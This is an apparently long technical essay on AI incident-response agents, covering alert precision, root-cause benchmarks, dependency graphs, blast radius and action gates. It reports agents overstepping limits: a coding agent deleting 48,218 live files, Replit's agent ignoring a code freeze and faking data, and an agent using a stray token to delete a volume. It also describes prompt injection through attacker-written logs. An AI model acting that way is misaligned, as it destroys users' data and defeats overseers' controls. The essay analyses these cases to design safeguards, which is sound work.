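The clearest case of an unchecked dependency occurred on a developer's computer rather than in a public service. In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software by working only on copies of the files. One job required a fresh test copy, and the existing script could not refresh the old one, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script. TechRadar's *I broke something* reports that the old copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, the agent's script protected the links themselves but not the folders beneath them. It deleted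 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, along with the local version history that could have restored them. The developer had no remote backup. The agent had permission to delete the old copy and had correctly identified it as a copy, but it had not established where the links led. The developer has since deleted the original post, which makes the account hard to verify.

### Limits of the public record

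These cases became public because a customer complained, employees spoke to a newspaper, or a company chose to explain what happened. Reporting is voluntary, and an operator whose agent makes an outage ten minutes longer has little reason to announce it. Dramatic deletions are therefore probably overrepresented, and restarts that do minor harm may never be reported, especially if the engineers who repair the damage attribute the whole outage to the original fault.

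Incident databases have the same problem because they rely largely on the same accounts. The entry on Kiro in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes press coverage, a blog post and Amazon's reply. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data.

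Agents are also easily blamed for outages they may not have caused. In November 2026, failures disrupted several large American organisations, including banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, that botched security patches had played a part in the bank and NSA outages. AI models had found vulnerabilities faster than staff could safely fix them. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports different causes for other failures that week, including a router fault at the Federal Aviation Administration and two software bugs at Microsoft. Neither article identifies an agent that changed a production system on its own.

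Some widely described agent outages are forecasts. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), by a Cisco executive, opens with an invented scene in which three agents bring down a database in two minutes. The real outages the article cites involved conventional automation. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects agents to fail at a difficult repair, make the outage worse and leave humans to separate the original fault from the agents' changes. In August 2026, Hochstein was still describing this as a future incident. The AWS case may already be a small example, but nobody outside Amazon can tell without the post-mortem.

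None of these sources supports a failure rate. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but even a perfect count of harmful cases would not give a rate without the total number of actions that agents took. The 188 cases would be almost 2% of 10,000 actions but less than 0.002% of ten million. A company can calculate a rate for its own agent only if it logs every action and checks the outcome of each.

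## Deciding whether an alert justifies action

How an incident-response agent should act on an alert depends on how reliable the alert is. Monitoring software sometimes raises false positives, which are alerts that occur when no fault needs action. In the shop, a planned sale might double traffic and push a checkout measurement over its threshold while shoppers can still pay without trouble. Restarting the checkout service then would interrupt a healthy service at its busiest time.

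A true alert can still point to the wrong component. In the running example, checkout really is slow, but the leak is in payments. Zhao and colleagues warn that retries and queues can make a service affected by a fault look more abnormal than the service that caused it. An agent that repairs whichever service has the worst measurements may therefore repair an affected service instead of the faulty one.

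An alert can also be accurate when it fires but out of date by the time the agent acts. GitHub's network break ended by itself after 43 seconds. If an agent restarts a service just as a fault clears by itself, the agent's log will show a successful repair, and engineers who read it will trust the restart more than they should.

A second measurement can show that an alert is a false positive. Showing that the cause lies elsewhere requires a diagnosis, and showing that a fault is already clearing requires watching it over time.

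### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Monitoring software checks for faults far more often than faults occur. Suppose it makes 10,000 checks, of which 10 coincide with real faults. If it detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alert on 0.5% of the other checks, it produces 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 9 ÷ 59, or about 15%. Although the software is correct on more than 99% of its checks, an agent that restarted a service after every alert would be responding to a false one about five times in six.

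If p is the share of checks that coincide with a fault, d the detection rate and f the rate of misfires on healthy checks, then:

precision = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When p is small, misfires lower precision far more than missed faults do. Catching every fault would raise the shop's precision only to 17%, while halving the misfires would raise it to 26%. A vendor that advertises only a detection rate therefore omits the more useful figure, the misfire rate. Detection rates from published tests should also be read with caution, since Zhao and colleagues report that mislabelled data and lenient scoring have made weak detectors look competitive.

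Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on what the agent does next. It is plenty for reading logs, which takes few resources and changes nothing. Restarting a service on every alert would be worthwhile only if a useful restart prevented more than five and a half times as much harm as a needless one caused. A microreboot might meet that condition, but a database failover is unlikely to.

Measured rates from large operators would make this sum more realistic, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give none in Google's white paper. They explain only how false positives arise. Statistical anomalies in noisy production measurements do not always affect users, and software can easily misclassify a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic as a failure. A company therefore needs to measure the precision of its own alerts by asking engineers to label past ones. A small sample gives only a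 rough estimate. If 9 of 59 labelled alerts were true, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from about 8% to 27%.

### What a second signal adds

Suppose the agent may act only when a second signal confirms the alert. If this signal confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 8.1 true alerts and 2.5 false ones remain. Precision rises to about 76%, but the share of faults detected falls from 90% to 81%, so a human should still receive the alerts that the second signal did not confirm.

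The second signal is 18 times as likely to confirm a true alert as a false one (90% ÷ 5%), so its confirmation multiplies the odds that the alert is true by 18, from 9:50 to 162:50. Confirmation from a third signal of the same quality would multiply the odds by 18 again.

This works only if the signals go wrong for different reasons. If both come from the same broken collector, the program that gathers measurements from the servers, whatever causes a false alert also causes a false confirmation. In the worst case, the second signal confirms every alert and precision stays at 15%. Even a partial overlap lowers precision considerably. If the shared collector causes just 10 of the 50 false alerts, the second signal confirms all 10 and about 2 of the other 40. Precision is then 8.1 ÷ 20.1, or 40%, rather than 76%.

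Two dashboards that draw on the same data provide only one signal, and a second agent adds little if it reads the same logs as the first. Zhao and colleagues list agreement without independent evidence as the warning sign that several agents share a false assumption. They recommend using different kinds of checks, including fixed tests that do not rely on a language model, and assigning one agent to look for evidence against the diagnosis.

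User complaints are a more independent source because they don't pass through the service's own monitoring. Google's Detectr collects them from social media, support requests and product forums. It discards irrelevant posts, groups the rest into possible outages, removes noisy groups and writes a report for the responsible team. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Detectr was the main way Google's teams learned of many outages, and that it reduced the impact on customers by hundreds of hours in total. They do not say how many of its reports were false. Complaints are also a limited signal for an agent because they arrive only after users notice a problem, seldom identify the faulty component, and may never arrive for a small service.

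### AWS's outage of October 2025

A faulty measurement helped prolong one of AWS's largest recent outages, which the company describes in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the address record for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, became empty in the Northern Virginia region. Engineers restored the record by 2:25 AM the next morning, but the systems that start and connect virtual machines had fallen far behind and took hours to clear the backlog. Meanwhile, some new machines started before they received their network configuration.

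AWS's Network Load Balancer spreads incoming traffic over many servers, and a separate system tests its nodes and takes any that fail out of service. In one incident, that system brought new machines into service before their network configuration was complete, so some checks failed even though the node and the servers behind it were healthy. If the next check succeeded, the same capacity returned to service. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results, which triggered automatic failover between availability zones, the separate groups of data centres within a region. The failover took working capacity out of service, and customers' applications had connection errors where the remaining capacity could not carry the load.

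AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, but engineers did not switch off the automatic failover until 9:36 AM. AWS says switching it off restored all the healthy capacity and resolved the errors. Engineers switched failover on again at 2:09 PM, after the virtual machine service had recovered. The failed health checks had also caused automation to terminate machines used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, from 7:04 AM. New machines were still hard to start, so Lambda was short of capacity until 11:27 AM.

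Repeating the health check produced a different result but no better evidence, because both results came from the same system. Successful customer connections through the supposedly failed nodes could have provided an independent signal. The pattern of failures was also informative, because when many separate components seem to fail and recover together, a fault in whatever measures them is often the simpler explanation. AWS has announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. Such a limit reduces the damage even when nobody yet knows whether the checks are right.

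The address record ended up empty because a program relied on a safety check that had gone out of date. Several copies of the program update DynamoDB's address records, and each confirms once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use. One copy ran into unusual delays. While it was working, another copy installed a much newer plan, which the slow copy then overwrote with its old one. A clean-up job deleted the old plan because of its age, which removed all the addresses. An agent faces the same risk if it confirms an alert, spends ten minutes investigating or waiting for approval, and then acts without checking the alert again.

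A related weakness is that a rule for missing data does not protect against wrong data. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as designed, and its designers had planned for a failure of the system that supplies account data. But that system returned invalid answers instead of failing, and the site locked out legitimate users.

### How often agents find the right cause

Once the agent has good reason to believe a fault exists, it still has to locate the fault. The best-known early test was OpenRCA, published in 2025, which gave agents 335 past failures and more than 68 GB of logs, measurements and traces (records of each request's path through the services). The best agent solved 11.34% of the cases.

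Results have since improved, but they depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues report that in OpenRCA 2.0, a 2026 successor with 500 cases, agents named a correct service 76.0% of the time, traced a verified path from that service to the symptoms 61.5% of the time, and found the complete set of root causes only 20.7% of the time. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), which compares several agent designs and models, finds a similar gap between naming the right services and connecting them correctly. The path matters when choosing a repair because an agent that names the right service by luck has no sound basis for predicting what a restart will do.

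ORCA-bench, another 2026 test, sets 1,079 on-call tasks on a live system. Zhao and colleagues report that agents made up causes in up to 40% of cases, and that access to the source code changed every measure of performance. The test uses only one system, so the rate could be quite different at another company.

Scores for named models come mostly from smaller studies. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports a test of RCLAgent, a diagnostic agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 70 OpenRCA cases. The agent named the right component in 8 cases. In another 6 it chose the right service but the wrong copy, so a restart would have hit a healthy copy and left the faulty one running. It earned a full score in none, partly because it never predicts the reason or starting time that many of the questions require. It also relies on the trace that is slowest compared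 with normal, but many of the faults were in machines that produce no traces. The result therefore reflects the agent's design as well as the model.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the model from those of the design. They gave six open-weight models, which companies can run on their own computers, a prepared list of alerts and simple tools for exploring a map of the system. The table shows how often each model's first guess named the right location.

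| Model | Smaller system (24 entities) | Larger system (60 entities) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 11% | 2% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 35% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 36% | 4% |
| Command R+ (104B) | 30% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B), without tools | 34% | 3% |
| Random guess | 10% | 2% |

Model size made surprisingly little difference above the smallest model, and all the models did poorly on the larger system. In 54% of Llama 3.3's first guesses on that system, the route from cause to symptom was possible according to the system map, but only 4% of those guesses had the right location. A reviewer who checked only whether the explanation fitted the map would have accepted many wrong diagnoses.

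Riddell and colleagues also catalogued 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Models mistook the component that showed the symptom for the cause, settled on one explanation too early, kept a claim after later evidence had contradicted it, and cited alerts that did not exist. The shop's agent settled too early on the session cache as the explanation.

A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a correct repair. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 63 tasks that included repairs as well as diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41.3%, and a much smaller model they trained for the work solved 42.9%. In failed attempts, the agent often identified the faulty component but applied the wrong remedy.

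Newer versions of these models may do better, and researchers deliberately caused many of the test faults, which can be cleaner than natural ones. The figures are therefore a poor forecast for any particular product. AWS's claim of up to 94% accuracy among preview customers comes from different incidents. The test figures still show how errors accumulate. If 76% of confirmed alerts are true, and the agent names the right service for 76% of those, only 58% of its repairs will target a real fault in the right service. Without the second signal to confirm alerts, the figure is about 12%.

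### Giving the agent better evidence

Diagnosis usually requires more than one kind of data. Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, had experts label the evidence for 400 deliberately caused faults. In 62.5% of cases, the evidence came from at least two of the three usual sources (measurements, logs and traces), and in 31% from all three. Different faults can produce similar measurements, and a program may stop before it writes the log entry that would distinguish them.

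More data can nevertheless make an agent perform worse. When Riddell and colleagues withheld alerts based on measurements, the models located fewer faults, and without logs they misjudged the type of fault more often. But withholding alerts based on traces often improved the results. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and they led the models to focus on calls between services rather than other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. Traces were part of the expert evidence in 43% of Cai and colleagues' cases, so removing them altogether would be a mistake. It would be better to let the agent fetch the trace of a single slow request to answer a specific question.

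Written procedures can also help. Zhao and colleagues cite Flow-of-Action, a system that guides its agents with operators' standard procedures. It located the fault correctly in 64.01% of cases, compared with 35.50% for an agent that chose its steps freely. Procedures need owners and review dates, because an old one may describe components that no longer exist.

### Logs that outsiders can write to

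Outsiders can write some of this evidence, because web services often log what visitors send, such as search terms, user names and browser names. If the logged text is worded as an instruction, a person reading it would see an odd entry, but a language model may follow it because it receives the log and its own instructions together as text. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise operators to treat all telemetry, the data a running system reports about itself, as untrusted input and to keep it separate from the agent's instructions.

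An outsider can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, for example by sending deliberately faulty requests to raise the error rate, or by planting a false error message that suggests a cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that the effort of submitting a complaint filters out noise, but it would not deter a group that wanted to fake an outage. A repair should therefore never rest only on text or measurements that outsiders can control. Filtering suspicious text helps but is not enough, so limits on what the agent may do must hold even when someone has deceived it.

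### Checks before acting

The agent first needs to establish whether users are affected. If, for example, shoppers can still pay within the time set by the SLO, the agent can investigate and notify someone without changing anything. An exception is a fault that will soon cause harm, such as a disk that will be full within the hour.

The agent then needs a second source that collects its data differently. The shop could compare its own measurements with the card processor's count of completed charges, or run a test purchase from outside its network. If the two sources disagree, the agent should investigate the monitoring before it changes the service.

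Recent changes are often a good lead, but timing alone is weak evidence that a change caused the problem. In a company that makes 48 changes a day at random times, 86% of one-hour periods contain at least one. A suspect change should affect the failing service or something that service calls, and the measurements should have been normal until the change took effect. The payments release meets both conditions.

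Checking whether an alert persists need not delay the repair. The agent can read the alert again after its investigation, just before it acts, to see whether the measurement is still bad and whether it is improving or worsening. If the measurement is improving, the agent should wait. If it keeps switching between good and bad, as AWS's health checks did, the measurement may be faulty. Waiting prolongs the disruption when users are already losing service, so how long the agent waits should depend on how much harm the proposed repair could do.

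Finally, the agent should rule out at least one rival explanation. Zhao and colleagues recommend that it keep several hypotheses open, record the evidence for and against each, and look for the observation that would best distinguish between them. In the shop, a faulty session cache would slow the catalogue and accounts services as well as checkout, because all three read from it. The catalogue and accounts services are working normally, which is strong evidence against a cache fault. The trace of one slow checkout request would then show most of the time going to payments.

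The comparison works only if the shop measures all these services. A component with many sensors produces more alerts and can look more suspicious than one with none, so the agent should record missing data as missing, not as a sign of health. If the evidence fits both explanations equally well, the agent should report that, name the measurement that would distinguish them, and leave the restart to a human.

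## Finding what depends on a component before touching it

Once an agent has a reliable diagnosis, it needs to know what else its repair will affect. The agent in the PocketOS case deleted a volume without checking what else shared it. The shop's agent should check which services read from the session cache before restarting it. Operators record these dependencies in a dependency graph, a map of which services call which others. An agent can use the graph to estimate a repair's blast radius, the set of services or users the repair can affect. The estimate is usually too low because every method of building the graph misses some dependencies.

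### Where the data comes from

Dependency graphs are usually built from request traces. Tracing software gives each request an identifier, and every service that handles the request records it together with the call it received. An edge in the graph then connects each pair of services that exchanged a call. Traces show the calls services actually make, but old programs and products bought from other companies often lack the tracing code and leave no record. Tracing also slows a system down. Landau, Blanken and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple*, cite measurements in which full tracing cut the amount of work a system could handle by 38% to 44%.

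Large companies therefore trace only a sample of requests. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) describes one sampling policy at Meta that records one request in 10,000. At that rate, a nightly job that makes a single request would appear in the traces about once in 27 years. Rate limits and missing tracing code also cut short the traces that are recorded. In Meta's traces of a service that ranks posts, 80% of the call paths that reached a third level ended there at a service the researchers could not identify. Most of those traces did not reach a third level, so the loss mainly affected long chains of calls.

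A service mesh places a small program, called a proxy, beside each service and routes all the service's traffic through it. The proxy can record calls without changes to the service's code, but the dependency map will be incomplete if any service lacks a proxy. Landau and colleagues cite a study in which meshes increased processor use by up to 92% and response times by up to 185%.

Other tools observe connections from inside each machine's operating system. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports that such a tool found all 20 services of a test application, and 32 links between them, in three minutes. But the researchers wrote the application themselves and sent requests to every service at a fixed rate. They say they have no evidence of how the tool performs on code that runs rarely.

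Tools that only observe traffic can also lose track of which machines are communicating, because network equipment often replaces the sender's or receiver's address. Landau and colleagues' tool, Ripple, avoids this problem by adding an identifier to one packet of each connection, which the receiving machine can read even if the traffic is encrypted. In most of the nine combinations of application and network they tested, Ripple found every dependency and reported no false ones. However, the applications had only 16 to 34 dependencies each, and the time Ripple needed depended mainly on how often the services communicated, so it would be slow to detect a service that rarely calls another.

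Configuration files can list a database that a service is set up to use even if no request has needed it for months, though they may also list one that it stopped using years ago. Kubernetes and similar systems can report which machine each program runs on. A hand-kept inventory can add each component's owner and purpose, but it goes out of date quickly. Winchester, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity at Scale*, counted 64 new services and 157 removals in two weeks of data from Alibaba.

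Some dependencies are known only to engineers. *Managing Service Dependency for Cloud Reliability* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how Huawei's cloud business combines all these sources. Its system takes runtime dependencies from traces, reads configuration files, gets the locations of running programs from the orchestrator (the software that places programs on machines), and requires engineers to report what their services need during deployment.

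### Dependencies that the data misses

Winchester and colleagues found that 21% of Alibaba's services received fewer than ten calls in 14 days. One service had the 26th-highest number of callers over the whole period but ranked only 4,809th in an average minute, so a graph built from the last few minutes of traces would make it look unimportant. Even a small demonstration application can produce different graphs on different days. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) reports graphs with between 22 and 30 edges, depending on the run.

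Backup paths are easy to miss because a service may use them only when something else has failed. An agent that restarts a standby database because no service is calling it could remove the protection just before the shop needs it. Scheduled jobs are also easy to miss. If the shop's bookkeeping program reads the payments records on the last night of each month, a graph built from the previous week's calls will not include that dependency.

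Services can also affect each other without calling each other directly. If two services read the same database table, changing the table to repair one can break the other. Services may also communicate through a queue, where one leaves messages for another to collect later. In the demonstration application, checkout sends messages to a queue that accounting and fraud detection read. The researchers could include these links because the traces labelled queue traffic. A tool that looks only for direct calls would miss that accounting depends on checkout.

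Programs on the same machine compete for its processor and memory, which creates another link that traces don't show. Alibaba's machines ran an average of 15 program copies each, and only 9.1% ran just one. Restarting a program that uses a lot of processor time at startup could slow unrelated services on the same machine.

Almost everything depends on the systems that look up addresses and check identities, but traces can miss these dependencies. AWS's October 2025 outage began when a single address record became empty. Address lookups often do not appear in traces as calls between services. At Meta, the service with the most callers is a vault that stores credentials for other services, with 14,084 callers in a system of about 18,500 services. A program may fetch its credentials once when it starts and then keep them, so hours of traces can show no call to the vault even though the program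 cannot restart without it.

Two services that depend on each other can get stuck in a start-up loop. Suppose a shop's accounts service gets its database password from a vault, and the vault checks the requester's identity with the accounts service. While both are running, each can use what it obtained earlier. If both stop, neither can start again. An agent that restarted both healthy services together would cause an outage that further restarts could not end.

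Yang and colleagues' classification at Huawei is useful because it separates what a service needs during deployment from what it needs to keep running. *AID* (2021), an earlier study that Huawei's system builds on, shows why the difference matters. After a power cut at AWS, the database and load-balancing services restarted quickly but could not fully recover because both needed a storage service that was still down. Slow recoveries of this kind affected two AWS regions for days. These dependencies formed a chain, so restoring storage first could resolve the problem. When dependencies form a loop, no restart order works, and engineers have to break the loop in advance, for example by keeping an emergency password outside the vault.

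Huawei's classification has a third category, operational dependencies, for what operators and automation need to manage a service. Yang and colleagues regard these as usually weak because customers can still use the service without them, but they can be crucial for an agent. If the agent restarts the monitoring system, the shop keeps selling, but the agent can no longer check whether its next repair worked. An operator should therefore list everything the agent needs, including its login, its network connection and the model it runs on, and exclude those components from the agent's repairs.

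### How an algorithm finds what to restart

Bindschaedler, whose conflict keys prevent repairs from colliding, also proposes an algorithm for calculating which services an agent may restart and in what order. It starts from a service that shows errors. The algorithm is fixed and uses no language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same traces.

1. It takes the traces from the period of the errors and builds a call graph, with an edge from each caller to each callee.
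2. It follows the callees. It collects every service that the failing one calls, then every service those call, and so on.
3. It groups services that depend on each other. If checkout asked accounts for delivery addresses and accounts asked checkout for recent orders, the algorithm would treat the two as one unit.
4. It limits the result to 30 services and flags anything larger for a human to review.
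5. It orders the restarts so that callees come before callers. A callee is then stable by the time its callers resume sending requests. Services that do not depend on each other can restart in parallel, up to five at once.
6. It marks every service with more than 20 callers as one that the system must drain first.

The result is called a restart group. Bindschaedler ran the algorithm on 10,000 simulated faults in traces from Alibaba and 1,000 in traces from Meta. It took no more than 21 milliseconds in 99% of the Alibaba cases, fast enough to repeat before every action.

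The median restart group contained one service in both data sets. In the Alibaba data, 79.4% of the groups had only one service, mostly because the failing service called nothing else. Another 12% reached the limit of 30, compared with 0.9% of the Meta groups. Bindschaedler attributes the difference to Meta's sparser graph, but his Meta data covers only 392 services. Huye and colleagues built their graph of Meta's system from logs that cover every deployed service, and Winchester and colleagues calculate that it is about ten times as dense as Alibaba's. The small Meta groups may therefore reflect how little of the system the traces captured.

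### Why a small restart group can have a large blast radius

The restart group includes a failing service's callees because a fault in one of them may be causing the failure. But a restart mostly harms callers, which stop getting responses. In Bindschaedler's Alibaba data, a restart affects eight services at the median, 59 at the 99th percentile and 177 at most. The most connected service has 74 callers and 113 callees.

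The shop is small enough that a person can work out its dependencies by hand. The gateway calls checkout, catalogue and accounts. All three read the session cache and the database behind it, and checkout also calls payments.

| Service where the search starts | Restart group (follows callees) | Direct and indirect callers |
|---|---|---|
| Session cache | Session cache | Checkout, catalogue, accounts, gateway |
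| Payments | Payments | Checkout, gateway |
| Checkout | Checkout, payments, session cache, session database | Gateway |

The session cache calls no other component, so its restart group contains only itself. But the blast radius of a restart includes five of the shop's six other components: the three services that read from the cache, the gateway in front of them, and the session database. The database has no edge to the cache in either direction, but it receives the reads that an empty cache can't serve. To find the database, the agent has to identify the cache's callers and determine what each one does when the cache fails to return data.

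The last row shows a different problem. The alert in the running example is on checkout, whose restart group includes the session cache. A check that only tested whether the cache was in the group would accept the mistaken restart. The cache also has only three callers, far below the threshold of 20, so the algorithm would not require the agent to drain it. Since the cache, the database and payments do not call each other, the algorithm could put all three in the same batch.

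Bindschaedler chose a threshold of 20 callers because it marks the most connected 10% of services in his data, and he advises companies to set their own thresholds. In his tests, changing the thresholds by 50% in either direction did not change how often the agent did harm. He attributes this to limits on the kinds of action the agent could take. His limit of 30 has a weaker basis because he took it from the distribution of blast radii, which measures a different set of services from the one the limit applies to.

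The Alibaba figures are only a rough guide. Bindschaedler processed two million rows of a much larger data set from 2021 and found 5,459 services. Winchester and colleagues used 14 days of data from 2022 and found 64,751, one of which had 13,030 callers. The 2021 data also contradicts itself. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024) could accurately reconstruct only 58.32% of its traces without repairs, and 83.82% with them (*Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets*).

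A count of affected services also treats all dependencies as equal. If the session cache stops, checkout may fail completely while the catalogue still shows products to visitors who aren't logged in. Huawei's system estimates each dependency's strength by comparing how the condition of the caller and callee changes over time, and engineers use the estimates to label dependencies as strong or weak. The comparison can mislead because a third service may slow both down. Yang and colleagues report that the system has cut recovery times by more than 60%, according to Huawei's own records, but they don't isolate how much the labels contributed.

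### Capacity, timing and other work in progress

The graph shows which services might be affected but not whether they would keep working. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system of agents that repairs a large cloud provider's network. Before each repair, the system identifies the services and customers that a failure would affect, confirms that there is enough redundant equipment to replace the device temporarily, and checks whether other ongoing operations could make the impact worse. If the estimated blast radius exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the repair and calls a human. Malik, who works for Microsoft's Azure networking group, reports that no repair exceeded its predicted blast radius, but does not say how many repairs there were.

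The simplest capacity check is whether another copy exists. At Alibaba, 24.8% of services ran as a single copy, so restarting one of them would interrupt it completely. If there are several copies, the agent needs to check that they can do the same work, because a standby with an old configuration or missing data is not spare capacity.

Whether an agent can safely restart a copy of a service can depend on the time of day. Alibaba's traffic rose by an average of 80% between the quietest and busiest hours, yet 76.9% of the services for which Winchester and colleagues had data on running copies kept the same number of copies for two weeks. If four copies of a service each use 50% of their capacity at night and 90% at the daily peak, a rule such as "restart one copy at a time" is safe at night, when the other three would each run at 67% of capacity, but causes an overload at the peak, when each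 would need 120%.

Whether a full restart of the session cache is safe depends on the database behind it, which can handle 1,500 reads per second. Even if the shop's 10,000 session reads per second are its daily peak and the load falls as much at night as Alibaba's does, about 5,600 reads per second would remain. That is nearly four times the database's limit, so waiting until night would not make a full restart safe.

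Splitting the cache would help more. If ten copies each held a tenth of the sessions, restarting one at peak would send 1,000 extra reads to the database, along with about 450 that the other nine could not answer. The total of 1,450 is just below the limit, so a few retries would exceed it. At night the total would be about 800. The agent could then restart one copy, wait until it had refilled, and move on to the next.

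These figures assume that nobody else is working on the shop. If a maintenance job has already taken one copy of the database out of service, the database's real limit may be 750 reads per second. The agent should look up current releases, maintenance work and repairs by other agents before it calculates the spare capacity, and again just before it acts. Similarly, Huawei's system checks the condition of everything a service depends on before engineers upgrade that service.

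The right time to restart a component depends on staffing as well as technical capacity. At 4 AM traffic is low, but fewer engineers may be available to help if the restart goes wrong. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that considers the time of day, the workload of on-call staff and the service's importance to the business when deciding whether to act.

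### Acting on an incomplete graph

Bindschaedler tested his algorithm's accuracy on a social-network application with ten services, where he knew all the dependencies. Every service in the restart groups was a true dependency (100% precision), but the groups contained only 94% of the true dependencies (94% recall) because trace sampling had missed the rest. This is a good result, but the test was easy because the application has few rare paths and only ten services, while a large company has thousands.

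The graph becomes much less complete when fewer traces are kept. Bindschaedler reports that sampling half the traces leaves only 46% of the edges visible. He does not describe the test, and the figure is surprisingly low, because if sampling keeps each whole trace with equal probability, even an edge that appears in a single trace has a 50% chance of surviving, and edges that appear in more traces have a better chance. The figure may therefore depend on how he sampled, but it is a useful warning for companies that keep one trace in a thousand.

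Longer chains of calls are less likely to be fully visible. If each edge were visible with an independent probability of 46%, a chain of three calls would be fully visible about 10% of the time. Calls from the same request are often recorded or lost together, so the real figure may be higher. Missing edges also weaken the algorithm's safeguards. A service with 40 callers would appear to have about 18, which is below the threshold for draining, and a group that should have reached the limit of 30 could look small enough to need no review. Bindschaedler acknowledges that the software enforcing the groups can't correct a wrong one, and he considers it more dangerous for a group to be too small than too large.

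A company can estimate how much its own graph misses. Its engineers could list 20 dependencies they know exist, including scheduled jobs and backup paths, and check how many are in the graph. If it contains 17, recall is about 85%, although with so small a sample the true figure could be from 62% to 97%. The estimate will probably be too high, because engineers are most likely to remember the dependencies their tools already show them.

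When sources disagree about dependencies, the agent should combine them to estimate the blast radius and treat an edge in any source as real until an engineer rules it out. This makes some repairs look more dangerous than they are and sends more of them to humans, but missing a real dependency can cause an outage. The graph used to estimate the blast radius should cover at least one full cycle of scheduled work, which is a month for many companies. For diagnosis, the last few minutes of data are more useful because they show what is happening now. Each edge should carry the date it was last seen, and the agent should treat the callers of an unmonitored service as unknown rather than assume it has none.

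The agent can also check the graph against the session cache's server, which can list the clients connected to it at that moment. If the list includes an address that belongs to none of the three known callers, the graph is incomplete, and the agent should stop to identify the client. A short list is weaker evidence that the graph is complete, because address translation can hide several clients behind one address.

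If the repair is urgent and the graph is doubtful, the agent can start with a step that is easy to reverse. For a service with several interchangeable copies, such as payments, it can drain one copy and watch the rest of the system before it restarts anything. Any callers with a fixed connection to that copy will start to fail, and the agent can then restore the traffic. This won't reveal a job that runs next week. It also doesn't suit a single cache, because draining the cache sends the same flood of reads to the database as restarting it. If a component holds data, has only one copy, or supplies logins or addresses, an agent with an incomplete graph should leave the decision to a human. It should provide the list of known callers, the age of the graph's data and the services it could not observe.

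## Checks between the agent and production

An agent can estimate a repair's blast radius correctly and still carry out a repair that exceeds the operator's limits. To prevent this, the action gate checks each proposed action before it takes effect, then allows it, changes it, blocks it or sends it to a human.

### Why the agent should not approve its own repairs

An agent that checks its own proposed repair works from the same evidence it used to choose the repair, so it is likely to repeat any mistake it made. The shop's agent has attributed the slow checkout to the session cache, so it will probably also approve restarting the cache.

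*AIR* (2026) describes a system for handling incidents that agents cause. The agent checks itself, deciding whether an incident has occurred and carrying out the remedy, and *AIR* acknowledges that this can become less reliable on complex tasks. The paper suggests that the agent report its confidence so that doubtful cases go to a human, but this would not catch errors the agent is confident about.

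Fairly recent models still act on weak evidence. *OpenSec* (2026) tested agents on security incidents that included misleading evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first tried to contain the attack 27% of the way through the episode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until 70% and had the lowest false-positive rate, but all the models took more than four wrong containment actions for every ten correct ones.

*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, a workshop paper, tests GIRA, a design in which one component proposes actions and a separate gate authorises them. In 2,250 simulated runs, attackers planted commands in the agent's inputs. Of these attacks, 64% succeeded without a gate and none succeeded with the full gate. The full gate also reduced the blast radius from 0.736 to 0.145 on the paper's scale, but mitigation took 4.7 steps instead of 2.4. A fixed program stood in for the language model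 to isolate the gate's effect, so the test does not show how a real agent behaves after the gate refuses an action.

### Identity and permissions

Instructions can't replace a gate because an agent can ignore them, as one ignored the code freeze at Replit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states the principle as "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." Its evidence for isolating agents consists of incident reports and includes no controlled comparison.

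A gate works only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a proposed Kubernetes design evaluated only qualitatively, calls this requirement complete mediation. In the simplest arrangement, the gate holds the credentials that can change production, and the agent can only read data and send requests to the gate. The PocketOS agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, so operators should also search for stray credentials the agent could reach.

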